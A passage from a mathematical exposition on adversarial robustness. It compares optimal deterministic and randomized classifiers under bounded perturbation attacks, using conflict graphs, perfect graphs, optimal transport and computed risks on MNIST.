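Once all three balls meet, the attacker can move every point to the centre. The probabilities of the three labels sum to 1 there, so $r_1+r_2+r_3\le1$ and the risk is at least $\tfrac23$. The deterministic optimum is still $\tfrac23$, because the attacker could already make any deterministic classifier misclassify two of the three points. With open balls, the gap between the deterministic and randomized optima is positive for radii above 0.707 up to and including 0.816.

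The randomized optimum jumps at the radius where the third ball meets the other two. A tiny change in the data can also make it jump. In an example from Kim and Kwon, with three equally likely classes and the $\ell^1$ distance (the sum of the absolute coordinate differences), the three balls have a common point and the optimal risk is $\tfrac23$. Shifting one data point away even slightly separates its ball from the other two and lowers the optimal risk to $\tfrac13$.

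### Unequal masses

Let the masses be $\omega_1\ge\omega_2\ge\omega_3$, with sum 1, and let the balls again meet only in pairs. A deterministic classifier can protect only one point, so its lowest risk is $1-\omega_1$, which it attains by protecting the heaviest. The best randomized classifier maximizes $\omega_1r_1+\omega_2r_2+\omega_3r_3$ under the three constraints above.

Suppose first that $\omega_1<\tfrac12$. Then

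$$\sum_i\omega_ir_i=a_{12}(r_1+r_2)+a_{13}(r_1+r_3)+a_{23}(r_2+r_3),$$

$$a_{12}=\frac{\omega_1+\omega_2-\omega_3}2,\qquad a_{13}=\frac{\omega_1+\omega_3-\omega_2}2,\qquad a_{23}=\frac{\omega_2+\omega_3-\omega_1}2 .$$

The three coefficients add up to $\tfrac12$, and all are positive because each mass is smaller than the sum of the other two. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most $\tfrac12$, and the half-and-half classifier attains this bound.

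If $\omega_1\ge\tfrac12$, write the same sum as

$$\omega_2(r_1+r_2)+\omega_3(r_1+r_3)+(\omega_1-\omega_2-\omega_3)\,r_1 .$$

This is at most $\omega_1$, and answering 1 everywhere attains it. Combining the two cases gives

$$\text{gap}=\max\big(0,\ \tfrac12-\omega_1\big).$$

The heaviest of three points has mass at least $\tfrac13$, so the gap is largest when the masses are equal. The gap can be larger with more classes, as discussed in the next section.

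The coefficients $a_{ij}$ also describe the best attack. With masses 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, they are $a_{12}=0.3$, $a_{13}=0.15$ and $a_{23}=0.05$. The attacker moves a mass of 0.3 from each of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to a common input, 0.15 from each of $x_1$ and $x_3$ to another, and 0.05 from each of $x_2$ and $x_3$ to a third. This uses up all the mass and leaves two classes with equal mass at each destination, so no classifier is right more than half the time. The gap between the best deterministic and randomized risks is 0.05.

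With masses 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the attacker pairs all of $x_2$ and all of $x_3$ with parts of $x_1$, leaving a mass of 0.2 at $x_1$ unpaired. Pairing a small mass $\eta$ of $x_2$ with the same amount of $x_3$ would let a classifier raise its accuracy from 0.6 to $0.6+\eta$. The balls are the same in both examples, so the best attack depends on the masses as well as the positions.

In all other arrangements of three points from different classes, the gap is zero. If all three balls share a point, the best classifier always predicts the class with the most mass. If only two balls meet, it leaves the lighter of those two points open to attack. If one ball meets both of the others but those two do not meet, it protects either the middle point or the two outer points, whichever have more total mass.

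### Why a threshold or the likeliest label does not help

With two classes, thresholding a randomized classifier at some level always gives a deterministic classifier that is at least as good. This fails for the half-and-half classifier on the triangle, because no threshold selects a single label in the overlaps. Two labels each have probability $\tfrac12$ there, so both exceed any threshold below $\tfrac12$, and no label exceeds a threshold of $\tfrac12$ or more.

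One can still split the randomized classifier into deterministic ones. Lay the probabilities of labels 1, 2 and 3 end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draw a number $u$ uniformly from it, and answer with the label whose piece contains $u$. Each $u$ gives a deterministic classifier, and drawing $u$ afresh for each query reproduces the original probabilities. With two labels this amounts to drawing a threshold at random. On the triangle it gives two classifiers:

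| Drawn number | Answer where balls 1 and 2 overlap | Where 1 and 3 overlap | Where 2 and 3 overlap | Protected point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u<\tfrac12$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | $x_1$ |
| $u\ge\tfrac12$ | 2 | 3 | 3 | $x_3$ |

Both have risk $\tfrac23$, while the randomized classifier has risk $\tfrac12$. The point $x_2$ accounts for the difference. The attacker must move $x_2$ into the ball around $x_1$ to fool the first classifier and into the ball around $x_3$ to fool the second. An attacker who does not know $u$ must choose one move and fails half the time. This cannot happen with two classes, because the decision regions of the threshold classifiers are nested. With three labels, the region of the middle label gains some inputs and loses others as $u$ increases.

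Choosing the most likely label doesn't help either. Two labels tie in each overlap, so the risk depends on how the classifier breaks ties. If it picks label 1 in both of that label's overlaps, the adversary can't cause an error on $x_1$, and the risk is $\tfrac23$. If it picks 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, the adversary can move each point into an overlap where it is misclassified, and the risk is 1.

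Exact ties are not essential. Suppose the winning label in this cycle has probability 0.51 and the losing one 0.49. The randomized classifier has risk 0.51, while always choosing its most likely label gives risk 1. This is close to the worst possible ratio, because choosing the most likely label at most doubles the adversarial risk, as with two classes.

### The attacker's problem as a barycenter problem

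To prove that an optimal randomized classifier exists for all data, it helps to start with the attacker. Suppose the attacker commits first, replacing each class distribution $\rho_y$ by a distribution $\tilde\rho_y$ without moving any mass further than $\varepsilon$. The best reply is to give each input the label of the class with the most mass there. Its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that is at least as large as every $\tilde\rho_y$. The attacker therefore solves

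$$V=\min_{\lambda,\tilde\rho}\ \lambda(\mathcal X)\qquad\text{subject to }\lambda\ge\tilde\rho_y\text{ for every }y .$$

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycenter of several distributions is the distribution they can all be transported to at the lowest total cost. In the generalized version, the classes may have different masses, and each needs to cover only part of $\lambda$. The attacker wants the classes to overlap as much as possible, because overlap makes $\lambda$ smaller.

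On the triangle with equal masses, the attacker sends half of each point's mass to each of the two nearest midpoints. Each midpoint then receives mass $\tfrac16$ from each of two classes, so $\lambda$ has mass $\tfrac16$ there and $\tfrac12$ in total. If the attacker had to send each point to a single place, at most two points could meet and $\lambda$ would have mass $\tfrac23$.

The minimum exists for closed balls. Some sequence of attacks has $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ tending to its infimum. No mass moves further than $\varepsilon$, so none escapes to infinity, and a subsequence converges weakly. The permitted moves form a closed set, so the limit is also a permitted attack, and it attains the infimum.

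### Groups of points and multimarginal transport

Suppose that after an attack, classes 1, 2 and 3 have masses 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at some input. We can divide this mass into three groups: one with 0.1 from each class, one with 0.1 from each of classes 1 and 2, and one with 0.1 from class 1 alone. If each group counts as mass 0.1, the total is 0.3, which is the mass required of $\lambda$ there. So an attack sorts the data into groups. Each group has at most one point from each class, the attacker can move all its points to the same input, and a classifier can be right about only one of them. The attacker wants the total mass of the groups to be as small as possible.

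In symbols, let $A$ range over the non-empty sets of classes, and let $\pi_A$ be a measure on groups with one point $x_i$ from each class $i$ in $A$. Then

$$V=\min\ \sum_A\int(1+c_A)\,d\pi_A ,$$

where $c_A$ is 0 if the closed $\varepsilon$-balls around the points of the group share an input, and infinite otherwise. The groups must together use all the mass of every class exactly once.

Ordinary optimal transport matches two distributions, and multimarginal optimal transport matches several at once. The problem above is not in the standard multimarginal form because its groups vary in size. García Trillos and colleagues put it in that form by adding a "ghost" element that fills the empty places in small groups. The cost of a group is then the best accuracy under attack on a data set containing only the group's points, with equal masses.

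For finitely many data points this is a linear program, and some best attack uses at most one destination for each possible group. Computing it still takes a lot of computation, because the number of groups grows with the product of the class sizes. García Trillos and colleagues applied a general-purpose algorithm to four-class subsets of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and they warn that such algorithms can become too slow with more classes. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that leaving out the large groups still gives a valid lower bound on the risk. For example, if all three balls of the triangle meet, leaving out the group of three gives a bound of $\tfrac12$ instead of the true $\tfrac23$.

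Every linear program has a dual, and here the dual is the classifier's problem. Let $g_i(x)$ be the probability of a correct answer that a classifier guarantees at a data point $x$ of class $i$. The dual problem is

$$\max_g\ \sum_i\int g_i\,d\rho_i\qquad\text{subject to }\ \sum_{i\in A}g_i(x_i)\le1$$

for every group whose balls share an input. For the triangle these are the constraints on $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. García Trillos and colleagues prove that the dual has the same optimal value $V$ for every data distribution, so the optimal adversarial risk over randomized classifiers is $1-V$.

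An optimal $g$ also gives a classifier. At an input $z$, the classifier gives label $i$ a probability equal to the largest $g_i(x)$ among the data points $x$ of class $i$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $z$, or 0 if there are none. These probabilities sum to at most 1, because data points that can all reach $z$ form a group. Any remaining probability can go to any label. On the triangle, $g$ is $\tfrac12$ at each point, so the classifier gives both labels probability $\tfrac12$ in every overlap.

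### An optimal randomized classifier always exists

For finitely many data points, this formula proves that an optimal randomized classifier exists. In general it may take a supremum over uncountably many points, and the result need not be Borel. In their later paper on existence, García Trillos and colleagues avoid this by approximating the attack:

1. Replace the ban on long moves by a charge. In $\mathbb R^d$, a move of length $t$ is free up to $\varepsilon$ and costs $n(t-\varepsilon)$ beyond it, with a maximum charge of $n$. As $n$ grows, the charge for every forbidden move tends to infinity.
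2. For each $n$ the cost is continuous, and the dual problem has a continuous solution $g^n$. The formula above, with the charge subtracted from $g^n_i(x)$ and negative values replaced by 0, gives a Borel classifier $h^n$.
3. The optimal values for these costs tend to $V$. Some subsequence of the $g^n$ converges weakly to a function $g$ that solves the dual problem for the original attack.
4. A limit of the classifiers $h^n$ guarantees at least $g_i(x)$ at almost every data point, so it is optimal.

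The last step needs a small repair. The paper defines the limit by taking the upper limit of $h^n(z)_i$ separately for each label $i$, but does not check that these upper limits sum to at most 1. They can sum to more than 1 if the $g^n$ oscillate over ever shorter distances, which weak convergence allows. Mazur's lemma fixes this by providing weighted averages of the $g^n$ that converge to $g$ at almost every data point. Taking the same averages of the $h^n$, and then the lower limit for each label, gives a Borel classifier that still guarantees $g$ at almost every data point. The lower limits sum to at most 1 because the averaged probabilities do.

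The theorem holds for any number of classes and gives more than an optimal classifier $h^*$. Write $R(h,\tilde\rho)$ for the ordinary risk of $h$ on the distribution $\tilde\rho$. There is also a worst-case distribution $\tilde\rho^*$ within the attacker's reach such that

$$R(h^*,\tilde\rho)\ \le\ R(h^*,\tilde\rho^*)\ \le\ R(h,\tilde\rho^*)$$

for every permitted $\tilde\rho$ and every randomized Borel classifier $h$. The pair is a saddle point, so it makes no difference to the value whether the classifier or the attacker commits first. On the triangle, the half-and-half classifier and the attack that splits each point between two midpoints form such a pair.

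The theorem does not give a deterministic optimum for many classes, although the 2023 review by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues says it does. García Trillos and colleagues cite the three-point example to explain that deterministic and randomized optima may differ with more than two classes. They write that in general "we cannot guarantee that $f^\star$ is a hard classifier", where $f^\star$ is their optimal classifier.

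### Whether a best deterministic classifier exists

Even when the randomization gap is positive, some deterministic classifier attains the deterministic optimum if there are $n$ data points. The risk of a deterministic classifier is the total mass of the points that the attacker can get it to mislabel, so the risk has at most $2^n$ possible values, and some classifier attains the lowest. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore write the best deterministic accuracy as a maximum over finitely many sets of points that a classifier can protect together.

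For infinitely many data points in $\mathbb R^d$, the existence of a best deterministic classifier depends on whether the attacker may move a point by exactly $\varepsilon$. If every move must be shorter than $\varepsilon$, so that the attacker is confined to an open ball, a best deterministic classifier always exists for any number of classes. Let $S_i$ be the set of points whose whole open $\varepsilon$-ball has label $i$. The accuracy under attack is $\sum_i\rho_i(S_i)$. Points from different sets $S_i$ and $S_j$ are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise their balls would overlap.

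Some sequence of classifiers has accuracies that tend to the supremum. As in the limit argument for closed balls and two classes, a subsequence of their sets $S_i$ converges in distance to closed sets $K_i$. Points from different sets $K_i$ and $K_j$ are still at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. Every point that lies in infinitely many of the sets $S_i$ belongs to $K_i$, so $\rho_i(K_i)$ is at least the limit of the masses $\rho_i(S_i)$. The deterministic classifier that gives label $i$ to every point less than $\varepsilon$ from $K_i$ is therefore optimal for open balls. If every class has a density, open and closed balls give each classifier the same risk, so this classifier is also optimal for closed balls.

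With closed balls and no densities, a best deterministic classifier may not exist. The following example has three classes in $\mathbb R^4$, regarded as the set of pairs of complex numbers. Take the vectors

$$(1,0),\qquad \tfrac1{\sqrt3}\big(\sqrt2,1\big),\qquad \tfrac1{\sqrt3}\big(\sqrt2,e^{i\varphi}\big),\qquad\text{with }\cos\varphi=\tfrac14 ,$$

and multiply each by all complex numbers of absolute value 1. This gives three circles. Spread each class evenly over one of them, with mass $\tfrac13$. Every point then has exactly one nearest point on each of the other two circles, always at the same distance of about 0.606. Let $\varepsilon$ be half that distance. The attacker can move two points of different classes to a common input only if they are nearest neighbours in this sense, and the only such input is the midpoint between them.

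Suppose we move from a point on the first circle to the nearest point on the second, then to the nearest point on the third, and from there back to the first. We end up about 23.3 degrees around the first circle from where we started. This angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, so repeating the trip never brings us back to the starting point, and the neighbours form endless chains.

A deterministic classifier cannot protect two neighbours, so it protects at most half the mass. To protect exactly half, it would have to protect every second point along almost every chain. Six steps along a chain lead back to the same circle, rotated by twice the angle above, so this rotation would leave the set of protected points on each circle unchanged, apart from a set of length zero. A measurable set that an irrational rotation leaves unchanged in this sense has either zero length or the full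 length of the circle. Two steps lead from each circle to another, so the outcome would be the same on all three circles. The classifier would then protect almost everything or almost nothing, which contradicts protecting exactly half.

A deterministic classifier can still have adversarial risk arbitrarily close to $\tfrac12$ if it protects every second point and rarely leaves two neighbours in a row unprotected. The deterministic infimum is therefore $\tfrac12$, but no deterministic classifier attains it. A randomized classifier that gives the two competing labels probability $\tfrac12$ each wherever two balls touch has risk $\tfrac12$, and no randomized classifier has a lower risk. The randomization gap is therefore zero for these data, even though this randomized classifier has a lower adversarial risk than every deterministic one.

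## Which data allow a gain from randomization, and how large it can be

For finitely many data points, the randomization gap depends on the mass of each point and on which points of different classes the attacker can move to a common input. With $K$ classes, the gap never exceeds $\tfrac12-\tfrac1K$, and for every $K$ some data attain this bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, calculations at moderate attack radii show that any gap is small.

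### Conflict graphs and set packing

Let the data points $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ have masses $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n$ that sum to 1. Two points conflict if they belong to different classes and the closed $\varepsilon$-balls around them share an input. The conflict graph has a vertex for each data point and an edge between any two that conflict. Dai and colleagues also use a conflict hypergraph, which contains every group of points, each from a different class, whose balls all share an input. These groups include single points and every part of a larger group. For the triangle in the previous section, the graph has all three edges once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.707, but the hypergraph contains the group of three only once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.816.

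With Euclidean distance, points from different classes form a group exactly when some ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains them all. Dai and colleagues find the smallest such ball from the distances alone. If $D$ is the matrix of squared distances and the centre of the sphere through the points lies in their convex hull, its radius $r$ satisfies

$$r^2=\frac1{2\,\mathbf 1^{\!\top}D^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

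where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. For the triangle this gives $r^2=\tfrac23$, hence the value 0.816.

Let $q_i$ be the probability of a correct answer that a classifier guarantees at point $i$. By the duality in the previous section, the best randomized accuracy under attack is the value of a linear program:

$$\mathrm{FP}=\max_{q\ge0}\ \sum_i\omega_iq_i\qquad\text{subject to }\ \sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\ \text{ for every group }e .$$

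A deterministic classifier guarantees either 0 or 1 at each point, and the earlier recipe turns any $q$ whose entries are all 0 or 1 into a deterministic classifier. The best deterministic accuracy, $\mathrm{IP}$, is therefore the maximum of the same sum over $q_i\in\{0,1\}$. This integer program is a set packing problem, where the goal is to find the heaviest set of points with at most one point in each group. The linear program is its fractional relaxation, so Gnecco Heredia and colleagues write the randomization gap as $\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{IP}$.

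Only pairs affect the deterministic optimum, because a set without conflicting pairs contains at most one point from any group. Groups of three or more can lower the best randomized accuracy, as in the triangle example when all three balls share a point. Given the list of groups, standard software efficiently solves the linear program for the randomized optimum, but finding the heaviest conflict-free set, which gives the deterministic optimum, is NP-hard in general.

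### A ring of five points

Five points of mass $\tfrac15$ lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. Neighbours are about 1.176 apart and other pairs about 1.902. For $\varepsilon$ from 0.588 to just below 0.951, each point conflicts only with its two neighbours.

Any three corners include two neighbours, which a deterministic classifier cannot both protect, so it protects at most two points and has risk at least $\tfrac35$. A randomized classifier can achieve risk $\tfrac12$ by choosing each of the two competing labels with probability $\tfrac12$ wherever two balls overlap. No classifier can do better if the attacker sends half of each point's mass into each of its two overlaps. Each overlap then receives mass $\tfrac1{10}$ from each of two points with different labels, so a classifier labels at most $\tfrac1{10}$ correctly there. Its accuracy over the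 five overlaps is therefore at most $\tfrac12$, and the gap between the deterministic and randomized risks is $\tfrac1{10}$.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give this example with each point in its own class, but three classes are enough. Points that are not neighbours do not conflict anyway, so they can share a class, and the labels around the ring can be A, B, A, B, C. With only two classes, some neighbours would have to share a label, because two labels cannot alternate around a ring of odd length.

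When points meet only in pairs, some optimal $q$ contains only the values 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1, which helps find the gap for unequal masses. Given any optimal $q$, we can raise all values strictly between 0 and $\tfrac12$ by a small amount and lower all values strictly between $\tfrac12$ and 1 by the same amount, or do the reverse. If the values of two conflicting points sum to exactly 1, either both change in opposite directions or neither changes, so the constraints still hold. Because the objective is linear, at least one of the two changes does not lower it. Repeating this removes all values other than 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1.

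On the ring, either all five values are $\tfrac12$ or those that are $\tfrac12$ form separate paths. On a path, one of the two alternating patterns of 0 and 1 does at least as well as $\tfrac12$ throughout. The best randomized accuracy is therefore $\tfrac12$ or $m$, whichever is larger, where $m$ is the mass of the heaviest pair of points that are not neighbours. Since $m$ is also the best deterministic accuracy,

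$$\text{gap}=\max\big(0,\ \tfrac12-m\big).$$

The five such pairs have an average mass of $\tfrac25$, so the gap is at most $\tfrac1{10}$.

At larger radii more points conflict, and the number of classes starts to matter. With equal masses the optimal risks are as follows.

| Attack radius | Deterministic, five classes | Randomized, five classes | Gap, five classes | Gap, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
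| Below 0.588 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.588 to just below 0.951 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 0.951 to just below 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/15 | 0 |
| 1 and above | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0 |

Once the attack strength reaches 0.951, every two points from different classes conflict. With five classes, any three consecutive corners can meet, but no other three can. A randomized classifier can then guarantee a correct answer with probability $\tfrac13$ at every point, while a deterministic one protects only one point. With three classes, always answering A protects two points, and no randomized classifier does better. A stronger attack can therefore widen or close the gap between randomized and deterministic classifiers.

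### The patterns of conflict that allow a gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues characterize the sets of data points that allow a gap for some choice of masses. Their theorem uses five terms from graph and hypergraph theory.

- A *clique* is a set of points that all conflict with one another. The hypergraph is *conformal* if every clique is also a group, meaning that the attacker can move all its points to one input.
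- A *hole* is a set of at least four points that form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours.
- An *antihole* is the reverse pattern, in which each point conflicts with every point of the ring except its two neighbours.
- A graph is *perfect* if it has no hole and no antihole with an odd number of points. (The original definition concerns colourings, and the strong perfect graph theorem shows that the two are equivalent.)

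The theorem covers every $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$. For given points, labels and attack radius, the gap is positive for some choice of masses if and only if the hypergraph is not conformal or the graph is not perfect.

The proof compares $\mathrm{FP}$ and $\mathrm{IP}$ with a third value. Let $\mathrm{FC}$ be the value of the linear program when the constraint applies to every clique, whether or not its points can meet. This adds constraints, so $\mathrm{FC}\le\mathrm{FP}$. A deterministic classifier protects at most one point of any clique, so $\mathrm{IP}\le\mathrm{FC}$. Hence

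$$\text{gap}=(\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FC})+(\mathrm{FC}-\mathrm{IP}),$$

and neither term is negative. The first vanishes if every clique is a group. By a classical theorem, the second vanishes for all masses exactly when the graph is perfect. If both conditions hold, no choice of masses produces a gap.

For the other direction, it is enough to put equal masses on the points of one offending pattern:

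| Pattern | Deterministic accuracy | Randomized accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clique of $m$ points, of which any $m-1$ can meet but not all $m$ | $\frac1m$ | $\frac1{m-1}$ | $\frac1{m(m-1)}$ |
| Odd hole with $n$ points | $\frac{n-1}{2n}$ | $\frac12$ | $\frac1{2n}$ |
| Odd antihole with $n$ points, every clique a group | $\frac2n$ | $\frac2{n-1}$ | $\frac2{n(n-1)}$ |

The smallest clique that is not a group has the form in the first row, because every smaller subset of it is a group. When $m=3$, it is the triangle, whose gap is $\tfrac16$. The second and third rows agree at $n=5$ because a ring of five is both a hole and an antihole. Any other data points can be given masses so small that they hardly change the two optimal accuracies.

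For a particular distribution, the condition is necessary for a gap but not sufficient. The triangle has no gap when one point has at least half the mass, and the ring has no gap when two non-neighbouring points together have at least half.

### Data that never allow a gap

With two classes, every conflict joins a point of one class to a point of the other, so the conflict graph is bipartite. Its cliques have at most two points, and all its cycles have even length, so it has no odd holes. It also has no odd antiholes, because one with five points is an odd hole and a larger one contains three mutually conflicting points. The gap is therefore zero, as the threshold argument showed for all two-class data. The same holds for any number of classes if they can be divided into two sets with no conflicts between points in the same set.

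Finite data on a line also have no gap, for any number of classes, so a positive gap for finite data requires at least two dimensions. Two points are compatible if they do not conflict, meaning that they share a class or lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Suppose $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ lie in order from left to right, with $x$ compatible with $x'$ and $x'$ with $x''$. Then either two neighboring points are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart or all three share a class, so $x$ is compatible with $x''$. Compatibility therefore puts the points in a partial order. Graphs that come from a partial order are perfect, and so are their complements, so the conflict graph is perfect. Intervals that meet in pairs all share a point, so every clique is also a group.

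The $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, is a common choice for attacks on images. Its balls are cubes with sides parallel to the axes. If every two cubes in a finite collection intersect, then their intervals along each axis also intersect pairwise and so share a value. Taking one such value for each coordinate gives an input that lies in every cube. Every clique is therefore a group, and a gap can arise only if the graph is not perfect. The triangle's gap disappears under this norm because the unit vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ first conflict at radius $\tfrac12$, where all three balls contain $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

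The ring still has a gap. For example, the points $(0,0)$, $(9,-3)$, $(12,6)$, $(5,12)$ and $(-3,8)$ form a ring at $\varepsilon=5$, since neighbours differ by at most 9 in each coordinate and all other pairs differ by at least 12 in some coordinate. Odd antiholes also occur. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct one from seven points in $\mathbb R^7$, and with equal masses its gap is $\tfrac13-\tfrac27=\tfrac1{21}$.

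### How hard it is to test for a gap

Known algorithms can check in polynomial time whether the hypergraph is conformal and the graph perfect. If both are true, the gap is zero. If not, the answer depends on the masses. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that deciding whether the gap is at least a given number $\alpha$ is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer has a short proof, namely a set of protected points heavy enough to push the gap below $\alpha$. But since $\mathrm{FP}$ is easy to compute, a fast test for every $\alpha$ would also reveal $\mathrm{IP}$, which is NP-hard to find. (Their appendix defines the fractional problem over the convex hull of the packings, which would make every gap zero. The proof needs the linear program above.)

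They also conjecture that no polynomial-time test can decide exactly whether the gap is positive, unless P = NP. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, one can derive this from the difficulty of colouring graphs:

1. Take a graph $G$ without four mutually adjacent vertices. It is NP-complete to decide whether three colours are enough to give adjacent vertices different colours.
2. Create three data points for each vertex, one per colour, all with equal mass and each in its own class. Let two points conflict if they belong to the same vertex, or if they have the same colour and their vertices are adjacent. A lemma in the paper shows how to place points in $\mathbb R^n$ so that they have any desired conflict graph.
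3. At most three of these points conflict mutually, so a classifier can guarantee $\tfrac13$ at every point. The three points of each vertex can meet, so no classifier does better. The best randomized accuracy is exactly $\tfrac13$.
4. A deterministic classifier reaches $\tfrac13$ only if it protects one point for every vertex. The colours of the protected points then form a valid colouring of $G$, and every valid colouring gives such a classifier.

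The gap is therefore zero exactly when three colours are enough, so a fast test for a positive gap would solve the colouring problem.

If no three points can meet, it is easy to test whether a deterministic classifier can match the best randomized one. Given an optimal attack, linear programming theory gives conditions that a deterministic classifier satisfies exactly when it matches the randomized one. Each condition involves only one or two points, and fast algorithms can decide whether any 0-or-1 values satisfy them all.

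### Data with a gap close to one half

Extending the triangle to more classes gives larger gaps. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues take the $K$ unit vectors along the axes of $\mathbb R^K$, each with its own class and mass $\tfrac1K$, and set $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt2$ with Euclidean distance. An adversary can then move any two points to the same location, but not any three. A deterministic classifier can be robustly correct on only one point, so its accuracy under attack is at most $\tfrac1K$, while a randomized one can classify every point correctly with probability at least $\tfrac12$. The gap is $\tfrac12-\tfrac1K$. For ten classes it is 0.4, with an adversarial risk of 0.9 for the best deterministic classifier and 0.5 for the randomized one.

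This gap shrinks in steps as the radius $\varepsilon$ grows. Any $m$ of the vectors can be perturbed to a common point once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$. From that radius until $m+1$ vectors can be, the best randomized accuracy is $\tfrac1m$ and the gap is $\tfrac1m-\tfrac1K$. For ten classes, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.233 at radius 0.816, to 0.15 at 0.866, and eventually to zero at 0.949, when all ten vectors can be perturbed to a common point.

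The example has only one point per class and does not work for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues therefore give a second construction, which works for every $\ell_p$ norm with $p>1$. It starts from a graph without triangles, such as the ring of five, and repeatedly applies a step that Chung, Cleve and Dagum published in 1993. Each step joins six copies of the graph without creating triangles. This multiplies the number of points by 6 and the size of the largest conflict-free set by at most 4. With equal masses, the deterministic accuracy after $t$ steps is therefore at most $\tfrac25\left(\tfrac23\right)^t$. The randomized accuracy remains at least $\tfrac12$, because no three points can be perturbed to the same location.

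One step gives 30 points and a gap of at least 0.23, and five steps give 38,880 points and a gap of at least 0.447. The number of classes can be much smaller than the number of points $n$, growing no faster than $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. These gaps all come from odd holes, since a graph without triangles has no odd antiholes with more than five vertices. Whether antiholes can also produce gaps close to $\tfrac12$ is an open question.

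### Why the gap cannot be larger

As noted earlier, replacing a randomized classifier $h$ with the deterministic one that always picks $h$'s most likely label at most doubles the adversarial risk.

Averaging over several rules gives a sharper bound, much as averaging over thresholds did for two classes. Draw a level $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and $\tfrac12$ and a label $k$ uniformly from the $K$ labels. Define a deterministic classifier $f$ that answers

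- $i$ at inputs where some label $i$ has probability above $1-\alpha$,
- $k$ at inputs where $k$ has probability above $\alpha$,
- a fixed label everywhere else.

These instructions never conflict, because a label with probability above $1-\alpha$ leaves less than $\alpha$ for the others.

Now take a labelled input $(x,y)$, and let $g$ be the lowest probability that $h$ gives to $y$ within the attacker's reach. The classifier $f$ is right at this input under every attack if $g>1-\alpha$, or if $g>\alpha$ and $k=y$. For $g\le\tfrac12$ only the second case can occur, and its chance is $2g/K$. For $g>\tfrac12$ the total chance is $(2g-1)+(2-2g)/K$. In both cases the chance falls short of $g$ by exactly

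$$\Big(1-\frac2K\Big)\min(g,\,1-g).$$

Averaging over the data shows that at least one choice of $\alpha$ and $k$ gives a deterministic classifier with

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(h)+\Big(1-\frac2K\Big)\,\mathbb E\big[\min(g,1-g)\big].$$

The minimum is never more than $\tfrac12$. It is also never more than $1-g$, which is the loss of $h$ under attack. Therefore

$$\text{gap}\le\frac12-\frac1K\qquad\text{and}\qquad R^*_{\rm det}\le2\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)R^*_{\rm rand}.$$

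Both bounds hold for every data distribution, finite or not, and for both open and closed balls. The unit vectors attain both bounds, with risks $1-\tfrac1K$ and $\tfrac12$, so neither can be improved for any $K$.

| Classes | Largest possible gap | Largest possible ratio of deterministic to randomized risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 1.98 |

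With two classes, the procedure reduces to thresholding at a random level, which is $\alpha$ for one choice of $k$ and $1-\alpha$ for the other. With three classes, the triangle has the largest possible gap. The second bound also limits the gap to $(1-\tfrac2K)R^*_{\rm rand}$, so there is almost no gap when some randomized classifier is almost always right under attack.

### Continuous distributions

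The theorem on perfect graphs covers only finitely many data points, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues expect that extending it to general distributions will require optimal transport. A gap can also occur when every class has a density. For example, each corner of the triangle can be replaced with a class spread uniformly over a ball of radius $r$. If $\varepsilon\ge0.708+r$, any two inputs from different classes still conflict, so a deterministic classifier can protect inputs from only one class and has risk at least $\tfrac23$. If also $\varepsilon+r<0.816$, no attack can move inputs from all three classes to the same point, and choosing at random between the two competing labels still gives risk $\tfrac12$. Both conditions hold for $\varepsilon=0.76$ and $r=0.05$, and the gap is then $\tfrac16$.

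Dai and colleagues examine a similar case with 1,000 samples from each of three round Gaussian distributions in the plane, centred at distance 3 from the origin. They compare the best randomized risk with that of the better of two deterministic classifiers, one constant and one that divides the plane into three sectors. The risks agree up to a radius of about 2.5 for variance 0.05 and about 2.3 for variance 0.5, and beyond that the randomized risk is lower. The balls around two of the centres meet at radius 2.6, and all three meet at 3, so a gap should appear between these radii. The comparison does not measure the size of this gap, because other deterministic classifiers might do better than these two.

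Work from 2026 on continuous distributions studies other properties of the optimum. Kim and Kwon study how the optimal randomized risk on a random sample fluctuates around its expected value. They prove a central limit theorem for any number of classes when the dual problem has a unique solution, and they prove uniqueness for two classes under conditions on the densities. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) considers two-label classifiers, each described by a single region. It shows that the distance between an optimal region under attack and the Bayes region is at most of order $\varepsilon$, under conditions on the densities and on the smoothness of the Bayes boundary.

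### Optimal risks computed on image data

Dai and colleagues treat each image in a data set as a data point and compute the optimal randomized risk under Euclidean attacks. For three classes they can include all groups, so their values are exact. The table gives their results for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 and the largest gap that the bound $(1-\tfrac2K)R^*_{\rm rand}$ allows, which is a third of the optimal randomized risk for three classes.

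| Attack radius | Randomized risk, all training images | Randomized risk, 1,000 images per digit | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 0.0015 |
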